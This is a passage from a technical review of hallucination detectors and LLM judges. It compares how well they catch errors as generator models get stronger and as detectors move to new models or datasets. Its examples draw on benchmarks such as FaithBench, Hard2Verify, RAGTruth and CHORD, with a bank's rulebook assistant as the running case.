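Tang and colleagues attribute the decline on CNN/DM to a change in the errors, from obvious ones such as repetition in old summarisers to subtler ones in newer models. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. When they used a single cut-off for all of the newest CNN/DM summaries, QAFactEval's score rose to 67.8% and SummaC-Conv's fell to 61.0%, which reversed their order. The age groups also draw on different annotation projects, which do not always agree. Annotators in one project found that BART mostly misrepresented things in the article, while those in another found more additions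 that the article did not support. Some of the apparent difference between old and new models may therefore come from differences between annotators.

### Summaries by chat models

BART and T5 were much weaker than the chat models that followed them. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on four datasets that span this change. The table shows balanced accuracy when each detector judged the whole summary at once. The language models in the last three rows used the same prompt.

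| Detector | AggreFact (BART, T5, PEGASUS) | RAGTruth (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral) | TofuEval (GPT-3.5, Vicuna, WizardLM) | FaithBench (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight others) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (355M) | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |
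| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The two smallest detectors did clearly worse on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on AggreFact. HHEM lost 12 points on RAGTruth even though its training data included RAGTruth answers. But not every detector got worse as the generators moved from BART to GPT-4. The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck stayed near 79% on all three datasets, and Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o did slightly better on the chat models' summaries than on the older ones. The small detectors' losses may have more than one cause, since the datasets also differ in their documents, with TofuEval using meetings rather than news.

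All six detectors do badly on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the newest generators, but this does not show that detection breaks down on modern models. Bao and colleagues selected 75 articles because existing detectors often disagreed about summaries of them, and this affects the scores. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every summary in a test, one of them is right each time, so their balanced accuracies must average exactly 50%, however subtle or obvious the errors are. Bao and colleagues used more than two detectors and selected whole articles, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. HHEM and GPT-4o were both used in the selection. MiniCheck was not, but it may well struggle with the same cases.

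HHEM's low score also depends on how it received the summaries. When Llama 3.3 70B first split them into claims, HHEM scored 66.7% on FaithBench, 67.7% on RAGTruth and 60.9% on TofuEval, with no apparent decline on the newest generators. FaithBench is a good source of difficult errors, but it can't be used to estimate how often a detector would miss errors in a modern model's ordinary output.

FaithJudge, which gives the judge annotated summaries of the same article, shows that many of these difficult errors are detectable. Besides the gain for Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, it raised o3-mini's score on FaithBench to 84.0%, from 68.8% with its best ordinary prompt. With these annotated examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations (81%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). Its detection rate rose with the number of examples.

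This gain has two plausible explanations. The examples may teach the judge how annotators distinguish fair inferences from unsupported ones, which should help with other articles too. Or they may reveal the mistake itself, because models summarising the same article can go wrong in the same place. Tamber and colleagues did not separate these explanations. The difference would matter to the bank whenever an employee asked about a page that nobody had annotated.

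As summarisers improve, it also becomes less clear what should count as an error. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) discusses an article reporting that Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times, which is true, but a reader can only confirm it by knowing that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and older models. On average, about 9% of a model's sentences needed outside knowledge of this kind, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. With a strong generator, debatable sentences may be as common as clear errors, and a detector's measured detection rate will depend heavily on how the annotators treated them. Both rates may be higher than usual because the articles came from FaithBench.

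Within RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.866 on answers by the two OpenAI models and 0.913 on answers by the four open ones. They caution that this split mostly follows how often each generator hallucinates, and that pooling generators with different error rates can itself raise AUROC. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that detection gets modestly worse as generators get stronger. Changing to a generator of similar strength seems to matter even less. In *HalluPeer* (2026), detectors trained on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into peer reviews did almost as well on errors inserted by two other open models.

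### Solutions that a judge must check by reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of generator strength more directly. They took GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each one judge answers by all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which Zhou and colleagues used to label the responses. The judge received only the problem and the response, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

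Each generator answered each problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues drew eight of these responses for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible, so that a strong generator's answers contained about as many errors as a weak one's. Because strong generators tend to fail on harder problems, the researchers compared detection rates only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. They randomly chose one wrong response per problem from each generator and repeated the random choice eight times.

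This controlled comparison is the source of the drop mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's mathematical errors but 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Detection fell as generators got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. False alarms fell too. In most pairings the judge accepted more than 70% of correct responses, and it accepted nearly all of those from the strongest generators. The judges were therefore more likely to accept a strong model's response whether it was right or wrong. A judge with a 17% detection rate cannot exceed 58.5% balanced accuracy, even if it never raises a false alarm.

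Judges accepted more of the correct responses on easy problems, but their detection rates showed no clear trend with difficulty. This makes it less likely that strong models' errors are hard to catch only because they occur on hard problems.

Faulty labels could explain part of the decline. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed one. A strong generator makes few real errors, so these false errors form a larger share of its apparent errors. Zhou and colleagues rechecked responses with several matching programs and two language models, which can catch misread answers but not wrong official ones. Matching problems, as they did, does not help either, because every generator can appear to fail on a problem whose official answer is wrong.

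*Hard2Verify* largely avoids this weakness because mathematical experts checked every step by hand. The benchmark contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems, with 1,860 labelled steps. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. When the same three models acted as judges, all of them caught its errors most easily. Faulty labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured.

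Scores on older benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well a judge handles stronger models' solutions. *Hard2Verify* and ProcessBench, an earlier test built from weaker models' solutions, both ask the judge to find the first wrong step. Both report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, which is zero for a judge that accepts every solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an open model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are also harder and more open-ended, so the stronger generators account for only part of these drops.

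### Why strong models' errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas strong models reason consistently from a mistake. In their example, two people each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 have two odd primes and one has two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

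Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, including the 10 pairs with an odd sum, but then added up all 36 pairs and concluded that the sum is always even. As judge, Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. On the same problem, GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, then reasoned correctly from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this mistake in its review and accepted the answer.

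This failure is not clearly a case of either distribution mismatch or a capability gap. The judge could solve the problem, and had done so when a visible contradiction in Llama's solution led it to do the calculation itself. It followed along when the argument was coherent. One example cannot show how common this is, but *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar weakness across several benchmarks. Models often missed a local error in an otherwise correct solution and were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.

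One remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before it reads the solution, but it may then reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong. In one case reported by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o got 1/5 on a probability problem whose answer is 1/3, and rejected a correct solution because the two answers differed. A judge that relies on its own answer will make this error more often on problems it is likely to get wrong, which probably explains why judges accepted fewer correct responses on hard problems.

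A detection rate can also fall even when the judge remains equally good at catching each kind of error. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. In 1,000 answers, a weak generator makes 70 obvious and 30 subtle errors, and the judge catches 69 of the 100. A stronger generator makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 30 subtle ones, and the judge catches 15 of the 40, or 38%. Although the stronger generator makes 60 fewer errors, the number missed falls only from 31 to 25, because the judge would have caught 54 of those 60.

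Judges may also share mistakes with the generators they check. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a judge that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

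Qwen2.5-72B's low detection rate on Qwen3-32B may be partly due to shared mistakes, since both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. Shared mistakes cannot explain the whole pattern, because judges from other developers also caught fewer errors as the generators got stronger. But choosing a small judge from the same series as the generator could make the problem worse.

### Whether a better judge makes up the difference

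Zhou and colleagues tested how much a stronger judge helps as the generator gets stronger, by comparing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B. They discarded the answers that each judge rejected and measured how much the share of correct answers rose among the rest. GPT-4o had its largest advantage with weak and medium generators on problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points, and the gap between the two was small. On the reasoning tests in ordinary language, Qwen2.5-7B had the higher detection rate.

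Some judges may do better than others against strong generators. *Hard2Verify* suggests that deliberation matters more than size, and GPT-4o usually answers without deliberating for long. The table shows balanced accuracy on single steps and on whole solutions, where a judge rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong.

| Judge | Reasons at length first | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
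| GPT-5 | Yes | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Yes | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Yes | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 48.8% | 55.7% |

Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-72B by a wide margin at judging whole solutions, with one-ninth as many parameters. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B came within six points of GPT-5, and its balanced F1 on single steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it could reason for longer. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to run the judge locally, though longer reasoning makes each check slower.

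Reasoning at length does not remove the effect of generator strength. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with two versions of Qwen3 that reason before judging, the detection rate started higher but still fell as the generators got stronger.

*Hard2Verify* presents another result as grounds for optimism. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions, each usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is easy to achieve, because a judge that accepts every step already matches the generator's score, and a judge that catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones exceeds it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reaches the opposite conclusion on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, where models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the problems.

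*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test here of judges on strong models' work, also reports mixed results. Experts marked 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, written by various leading models, and the researchers then tested 11 models as judges. GPT-5.5 detected 73% of the invalid proofs but also rejected 21% of the valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 49%, gpt-oss-120B 39% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%, and each rejected 4% to 6% of the valid proofs. Some of the detections were lucky, since GPT-5.5's detection rate fell to 55% when its explanation also had to match the experts' account of what was wrong.

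These rates probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues looked for informative cases by keeping proofs on which an open model with 35 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts when asked repeatedly. The rates are still useful for comparing judges. On a set of 31 doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs also tended to detect more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They were not consistently better judges overall, partly because GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, rejected many valid ones over minor omissions. A strong generator is also not always a strict judge. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote good proofs but accepted most invalid ones.

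Kong and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired proofs. This raised its detection rate on 94 held-out proofs from 52% to 77% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 24% to 19%. When they had the model check each proof eight times and accept it only if every check found it valid, detection rose to 85% and false alarms to 21%. GPT-5.5 detected 80% of the same invalid proofs, with a false-alarm rate of 37%.

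The test set is small, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, but the result suggests that much of the open model's initial weakness came from its training rather than its size. The eight checks helped because a single objection was enough to reject a proof. A majority vote, by contrast, cannot catch an error that most of the checks miss, and in *Hard2Verify* a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

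### What this means for answers with and without a source

The steepest declines all come from tests in which the judge had no source to consult. Zhou and colleagues, *Hard2Verify* and *AdvancedMathBench* gave the judge only a problem and a response, so it had to reconstruct the reasoning or recall the facts. This can be harder with a stronger generator, because its errors may occur in steps that look plausible to the judge or involve facts that the judge cannot recall.

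When the bank's judge checks an answer against the rulebook, the evidence is in the text however capable the generator is. If the rule allows 10 working days and the answer says 15, fluent writing does not remove the contradiction. The summarization results fit this account. Detectors lost about 10 points on CNN/DM but showed no clear loss on XSum, and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck held steady from BART to GPT-4. For comparison, the fall from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' study would lower balanced accuracy by about 25 points if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

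Detection is still likely to decline somewhat when the judge has a source to check against. A better generator will probably stop making the crudest contradictions, so more of its remaining errors will be conditions dropped from rules, passages combined wrongly or figures miscalculated. Small classifiers are already weak at detecting changed numbers and names, and checking an answer that requires a calculation is much like checking the solution to a mathematics problem. The bank can therefore expect a modest decline on questions that the rulebook answers directly and a larger one on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

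All of these expectations are based on generators that newer models have overtaken. The newest generators in FaithBench date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues' study includes GPT-4o, also from 2024, and Qwen3-32B, from spring 2025, which are between one and a half and two and a half years older than the models of December 2026. GPT-5, the strongest generator in *Hard2Verify* and in Ding and colleagues' summaries, came out in August 2025. Kong and colleagues' proofs are more recent, but they do not test whether a judge can compare an answer with a document. It is therefore unknown how much detection declines on source-based answers from the leading models of late 2026.

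Such tests also require more labeling as generators improve. If a model errs in 10% of its answers, people need to label about 1,000 answers to find 100 errors, but at 1% they need about 10,000. Selecting difficult cases, as Bao et al. and Kong et al. did, reduces this work. However, the resulting detection rates apply only to those cases, so a team that wants the rate for its own system still has to label a random sample of its output.

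## Testing a detector on a model it was not trained on

Researchers use "cross-model transfer" for two experiments. In one, the model that reads the text stays the same, and only the model that generates it changes. The bank would face this situation if it replaced the model behind its assistant but kept its judge. In the other, researchers train a detector on one model's hidden states and apply it to another's. The bank would face this if it kept the trained part of a detector but replaced the open model whose hidden states it reads.

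A linear probe, the simplest detector that reads hidden states, illustrates the difference. For each token it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the reader's hidden state at that token, a list of several thousand numbers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. New text changes the values in h but not the role of each position in the list, whereas switching to a new reader changes the role of every position and leaves w unchanged.

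### The same reader with text from a new generator

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the first kind in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to find wrong or invented names, dates, places and citations in long answers. The generators had no source to work from, so this tests factuality rather than faithfulness.

Five open models answered thousands of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of well-known people, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, then picked out the entities in each answer and used web search to label each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinations.

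They trained two kinds of probe on these labels. The linear probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The LoRA probe reads the same state and adds small trainable matrices to the layers below, so training can also adjust how the model processes the text. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

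The table shows how well each model's probes did on that model's own answers to LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for factual detail.

| Model | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 62% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 68% |
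| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |

For comparison, semantic entropy reached 0.72 on the smaller Llama and 0.71 on the larger one, but it needed ten extra samples per entity.

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of the five models on that model's own answers, then used it to score the other models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. All five models had answered the same 2,000 test questions, none of which appeared in the training data, so the test isolates the effect of changing the generator fairly well. The result supports Singh and colleagues' view, which they could not test with their own data, that it matters little which model wrote an answer.

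Larger readers did better on every generator's text. Size may not be the only reason, since a larger reader also gets a larger LoRA adapter, as Obeso and colleagues point out. The Llama readers may also have had more training data, because the study had 8,000 labelled long answers from each Llama model and 2,000 from each of the others.

Every reader also did worse on text from larger generators. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, but Obeso and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that a large model includes more true facts that a small reader does not know, so the reader treats them as suspect. In that case the main problem would be false alarms, whereas the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted too many wrong answers. AUROC falls in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which is happening here.

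These scores are only as reliable as the labels. A person who independently checked 50 of the labelled entities agreed with 84% of the labels, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second check, a language model reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than those in ordinary model output, so the labels in the main dataset may be less accurate.

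Claude labelled both the training and test data, so systematic labelling errors could make the transfer look better than it is. Claude was instructed to choose "insufficient information" for obscure claims that it could not confirm, and those claims then counted as hallucinations. A probe could therefore gain part of its score by recognising obscure details, whether true or false. This would carry over easily to a new generator, because obscure details look much the same whichever model writes them. When Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, labelled 224 of the answers, AUROC rose by about 0.01. This suggests that the results do not depend on one model's mistakes, but Opus presumably worked from the same instructions.

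Even without these doubts, the probes are not good enough to use on their own. Obeso and colleagues consider a detection rate of about 70% at 10% false alarms too low for production. The false-alarm rate applies to each entity, so a long answer with 20 correct entities would trigger two false alarms on average. When they used the probes to block doubtful answers, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

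The transfer result may not apply to judges that give a verdict in words. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences from their own long answers contained hallucinations, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for this question helped little. The transfer test also leaves out the strongest generators. The largest generator it includes, Llama 3.3 70B, was already well behind the best closed models when it was released in December 2024.

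Using a separate reader requires an extra pass through that reader, whereas in the study's main setup the model monitors itself and has already computed the hidden states. However, the LoRA adapter can change a separate reader freely because the reader writes nothing for users. When a model monitors itself, the adapter also affects what it writes. Without a penalty for such changes, Llama 3.1 8B won only 36% of comparisons against its original version.

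### A trained detector on another model's hidden states

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of transfer. Their pilot used three models with about eight billion parameters each and hidden states of the same length. Three standard detectors worked well on the model that supplied their training data but fell close to chance on the other two. In a further test on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on the raw hidden states of one model had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on the other.

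The second model's hidden states may still contain the information despite the poor result. Both models may represent the difference between a supported and an invented date, but store it in different positions or combinations of positions. Weights that pick it out in the first model would then pick out something irrelevant in the second.

Deng and colleagues looked for features that different models share. One candidate is the relation between two tokens, t and t′, in the same answer:

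R(t, t′) = exp(−|t − t′|/τ) · ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖

The first factor reduces the weight of tokens that are far apart in the text, at a rate set by τ. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. Deng and colleagues used these relations as weights to average the hidden states of several tokens and trained a classifier on the result. They did the same with relations between layers and between blocks of positions within the hidden state.

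| What the classifier receives | AUROC on another model |
|---|---:|
| Raw hidden states | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three kinds of relation together | 0.69–0.73 |

Semantic entropy, which needs no training, reached about 0.75 in the same test, so these simple relations were not yet worth using in practice.

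It is not obvious why they transfer at all. The classifier receives averages of hidden states, which depend on which position holds which value. The distances between hidden states could plausibly follow the same pattern across models, since they don't change if the positions in both lists are shuffled in the same way, but the classifier uses them only to weight the averages. Deng and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing neighbours. For each of 5,000 examples, they found the ten most similar examples according to each model. Two models had 3% to 11% of these neighbours in common when raw hidden states were used, and 15% to 30% when the three kinds of relation were used together. Chance would give 0.2%.

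The full CHORD detector learns which relations matter instead of using a fixed formula. It takes the hidden states of three tokens near the end of the answer at three middle layers and splits each state into 64 blocks, which gives 576 pieces. An attention mechanism learns how to combine them. Training repeatedly sets aside one of the source models and favours changes to the detector that also help on that model. This makes the detector less likely to rely on features peculiar to one model.

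The main test used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained the detector on two families and tested it on the third. The table compares CHORD with InterrogateLLM, the best of the training-free methods.

| Task | CHORD, AUROC | InterrogateLLM, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question answering (average of four benchmarks) | 0.802 | 0.710 |
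| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.830 | 0.730 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.734 | 0.694 |
| Tool calling (xLAM) | 0.856 | 0.742 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 0.804 | 0.715 |

The four ordinary trained detectors averaged between 0.498 and 0.518. CHORD had the highest score for every model on every benchmark. It did best on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and supply its inputs, and worst on programming, where code may look correct but fail when run. Removing either of the two main parts of its design made CHORD about as good as InterrogateLLM. Its average fell to 0.708 without the learned relations and to 0.727 with ordinary training.

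CHORD cannot check a closed generator, because it needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. It could reduce labelling for a team that runs many open models, which would not have to train a detector for each one. An AUROC of 0.80 is well below what probes usually achieve when they are trained and tested on the same reader, although the tasks in the two studies are too different for a close comparison.

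### Why the two results are compatible

Transfer had little effect in one study but made ordinary detectors fail in the other because the studies changed different things. Obeso and colleagues kept each probe on the model it was trained on and changed only the text that model read. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, each model read its own answers, so the text and the hidden states changed together. Since changing the text alone had only a small effect on probes, the change in hidden states probably caused the failure.

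In another experiment, Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed, trained the detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The ordinary detectors averaged 0.637 to 0.680, well above chance, and CHORD averaged 0.780. The ordinary detectors could therefore learn something about hallucination that helped on new questions, as long as the model stayed the same. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training sets differed between the experiments. HALT also did poorly when Shapiro and colleagues switched from Llama's probabilities to Qwen's, which fits the same pattern.

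A trained probe is therefore specific to its reader, but the labelled answers used to train it can come from another model. Obeso and colleagues trained two probes for Mistral Small 24B, one on Mistral's own answers and one on answers by Llama 3.1 8B, and their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. If the bank moves to a newer open reader, it should train a new probe but can reuse its old labelled answers. If it changes only the generator, it can keep the probe and should expect a small drop in AUROC.

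In a third kind of experiment, which can also look like a transfer test, researchers train a new detector for each model to see whether the design works across models. Preiß (2025) did this in a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to recognise false answers to questions, and a classifier used the model's internal layers to predict when it was wrong. The results therefore do not show whether a detector trained on one model would work on another.

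One design, which summarises every layer and combines the summaries, had an average F1 of 0.63 and showed no trend with model size. Another, which compares the summaries with one another before combining them, fell from 0.71 on a one-billion-parameter Llama to 0.39 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models made fewer mistakes, which in itself lowers F1 and also leaves fewer examples to learn from, so the drop may have little to do with how well errors can be detected from the larger model's layers. The benchmark is also small, with only 817 questions, of which about 120 were available for each test.

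### Whether a new task costs more than a new generator

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) allows a direct comparison between the effects of changing the generator and changing the dataset. The detector uses 33 signals for each word of an answer. Twenty describe the text itself, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from DeBERTa, an entailment classifier, and six come from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model that measures how surprising each word is. A small neural network then processes the whole sequence in both directions, which helps because hallucinated words usually occur in runs. None of the signals comes from the generator, so changing the generator affects the detector only through the text.

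On RAGTruth, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.840 for individual words when its training data included all six generators. Itkin then left out each generator in turn, training on the other five and testing on the missing one. The average AUROC fell to 0.808, with scores ranging from 0.781 on GPT-4 to 0.829 on Llama 2 70B.

The fall of about 0.03 is close to the loss that Obeso and colleagues found with a different method and task, but it does not isolate the effect of testing on an unseen model. The 0.840 comes from pooling all six generators, which can itself raise AUROC. Itkin also does not give a score for GPT-4 when its answers are included in training, so GPT-4's score may be lower partly or entirely because its errors are harder to catch, whatever the training data.

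The test also makes transfer easier by leaving models related to the missing generator in the training data. When Llama 2 70B was missing, the data still included answers by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which may explain why it was the easiest to transfer to. The model most closely related to GPT-4 in the data was GPT-3.5. All six generators date from 2023, so none closely resembles a leading model of late 2026. Itkin also found that the signals from TinyLlama partly reflect a generator's style, which is a reason to expect a larger loss when the new generator writes very differently.

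Training on a different dataset lowered the detector's score on RAGTruth three times as much as leaving a generator out of the training data. When Itkin trained the same detector on PsiloQA, a set of question–answer pairs from 11 other models, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.744, about 0.10 below the score with matching training data. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, it scored 0.634. Itkin attributes the difference between the two results to the density of errors, since 53% of the words in PsiloQA are hallucinated, compared with 5.6% in RAGTruth. PsiloQA may also be harder. Without a score for a detector trained and tested on PsiloQA, there is no way to calculate how much training on RAGTruth lowered the result.

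A detector can also appear to work on a dataset without learning much about hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined detectors that read a generator's own activations and found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a benchmark with three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. The paper reports that for Llama 2 7B, 82% of the business descriptions in the test set contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the task.

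ReDeEP, the detector that Singh and colleagues used as a baseline, reached an AUROC of 0.73 in its main version, but a detector can get most of that score by recognising the format of the prompt. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else catches 54% of the wrong outputs and flags only 12% of the correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. Business descriptions are easy to recognise because their prompts contain JSON data, and a simple probe identified them perfectly from the model's activations. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP did much worse, scoring 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions.

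This shortcut disappears with a new dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B for each RAGTruth task. Within the three tasks, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.69. On the same model's answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, they scored 0.51 to 0.54. ReDeEP needs no training in the usual sense, but its tuned settings did not carry over well either. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

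In the SQuAD test, the reader and generator were the same model throughout, so neither can explain the drop. The labels may explain some of it, because people marked unsupported statements in RAGTruth, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A good detector of one kind of error may miss the other.

The table puts the changes side by side. The rows use different detectors and tests, so only large differences between them mean much.

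| What changed | Study | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Generator only | Obeso and colleagues | Typically 0.02–0.04 lower |
| Generator only | Itkin | 0.840 to 0.808 |
| Training on short answers, testing on long ones | Obeso and colleagues | About 0.10 lower |
| Training on PsiloQA, testing on RAGTruth | Itkin | 0.840 to 0.744 |
| Training on RAGTruth, testing on SQuAD | Dubanowska and colleagues | 0.64–0.69 to 0.51–0.54 |
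| Model whose hidden states the detector reads | Deng and colleagues | Near chance for ordinary detectors |

Detectors do not always perform much worse on a new dataset. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short trivia answers, while probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones. The LoRA probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.894 on LongFact and 0.896 on medical questions from HealthBench, which it was not trained on. Like the LongFact answers, the medical answers were long and full of factual detail, and their labels came from the same procedure. A change of subject may therefore matter less than a change in the form of the answers or in the definition of an error.

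If the bank's judge learned from news summaries and now checks answers about a rulebook, this evidence suggests that the bank should worry more about that difference than about a routine change of generator. However, the strongest new generators in these tests of a fixed reader were GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, so the loss on a leading model of late 2026 is unknown and could be larger.

Leaving out a generator also doesn't remove a shortcut based on the task. A detector that had only learned to recognise business descriptions would still do well on a new generator if that generator also made most of its errors there. Itkin's scores pool RAGTruth's three tasks, so this effect may account for part of both the 0.840 and the 0.808. Obeso and colleagues checked for a similar problem on Llama 3.1 8B by scoring dates, people, organisations and other common entity types separately. AUROC was similar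 across the types, so the probe was not merely learning that some types are wrong more often. The bank can check for this by measuring its judge separately on each type of question and comparing it with a rule that uses only the question type.

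## How similar the two models' outputs would have to be

The bank's developers have tested their judge on answers from the old generator and want to know whether the results hold for the new one. The two models' answers can be similar in style, in how often they are wrong, or in the kinds of errors they contain, and each similarity affects whether the results hold in a different way.

### Three kinds of change

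Each case consists of a question q, the evidence e, an answer a and a label y, which records whether the answer is wrong. The probability of a particular combination is

p(q, e, a, y) = p(q, e) · p(a | q, e) · p(y | q, e, a)

The first factor describes what employees ask and which passages the search step finds. The second describes the generator, and the third describes the rule for deciding whether an answer is wrong. Replacing the generator changes only the second factor directly.

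If x stands for the question, evidence and answer together, the joint distribution is p(x, y). *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) distinguishes three ways this distribution can change between training and use.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the old generator quoted one rule at a time, and the new one writes longer answers that combine several. These answers are unfamiliar to the judge, but whether a given answer is right doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

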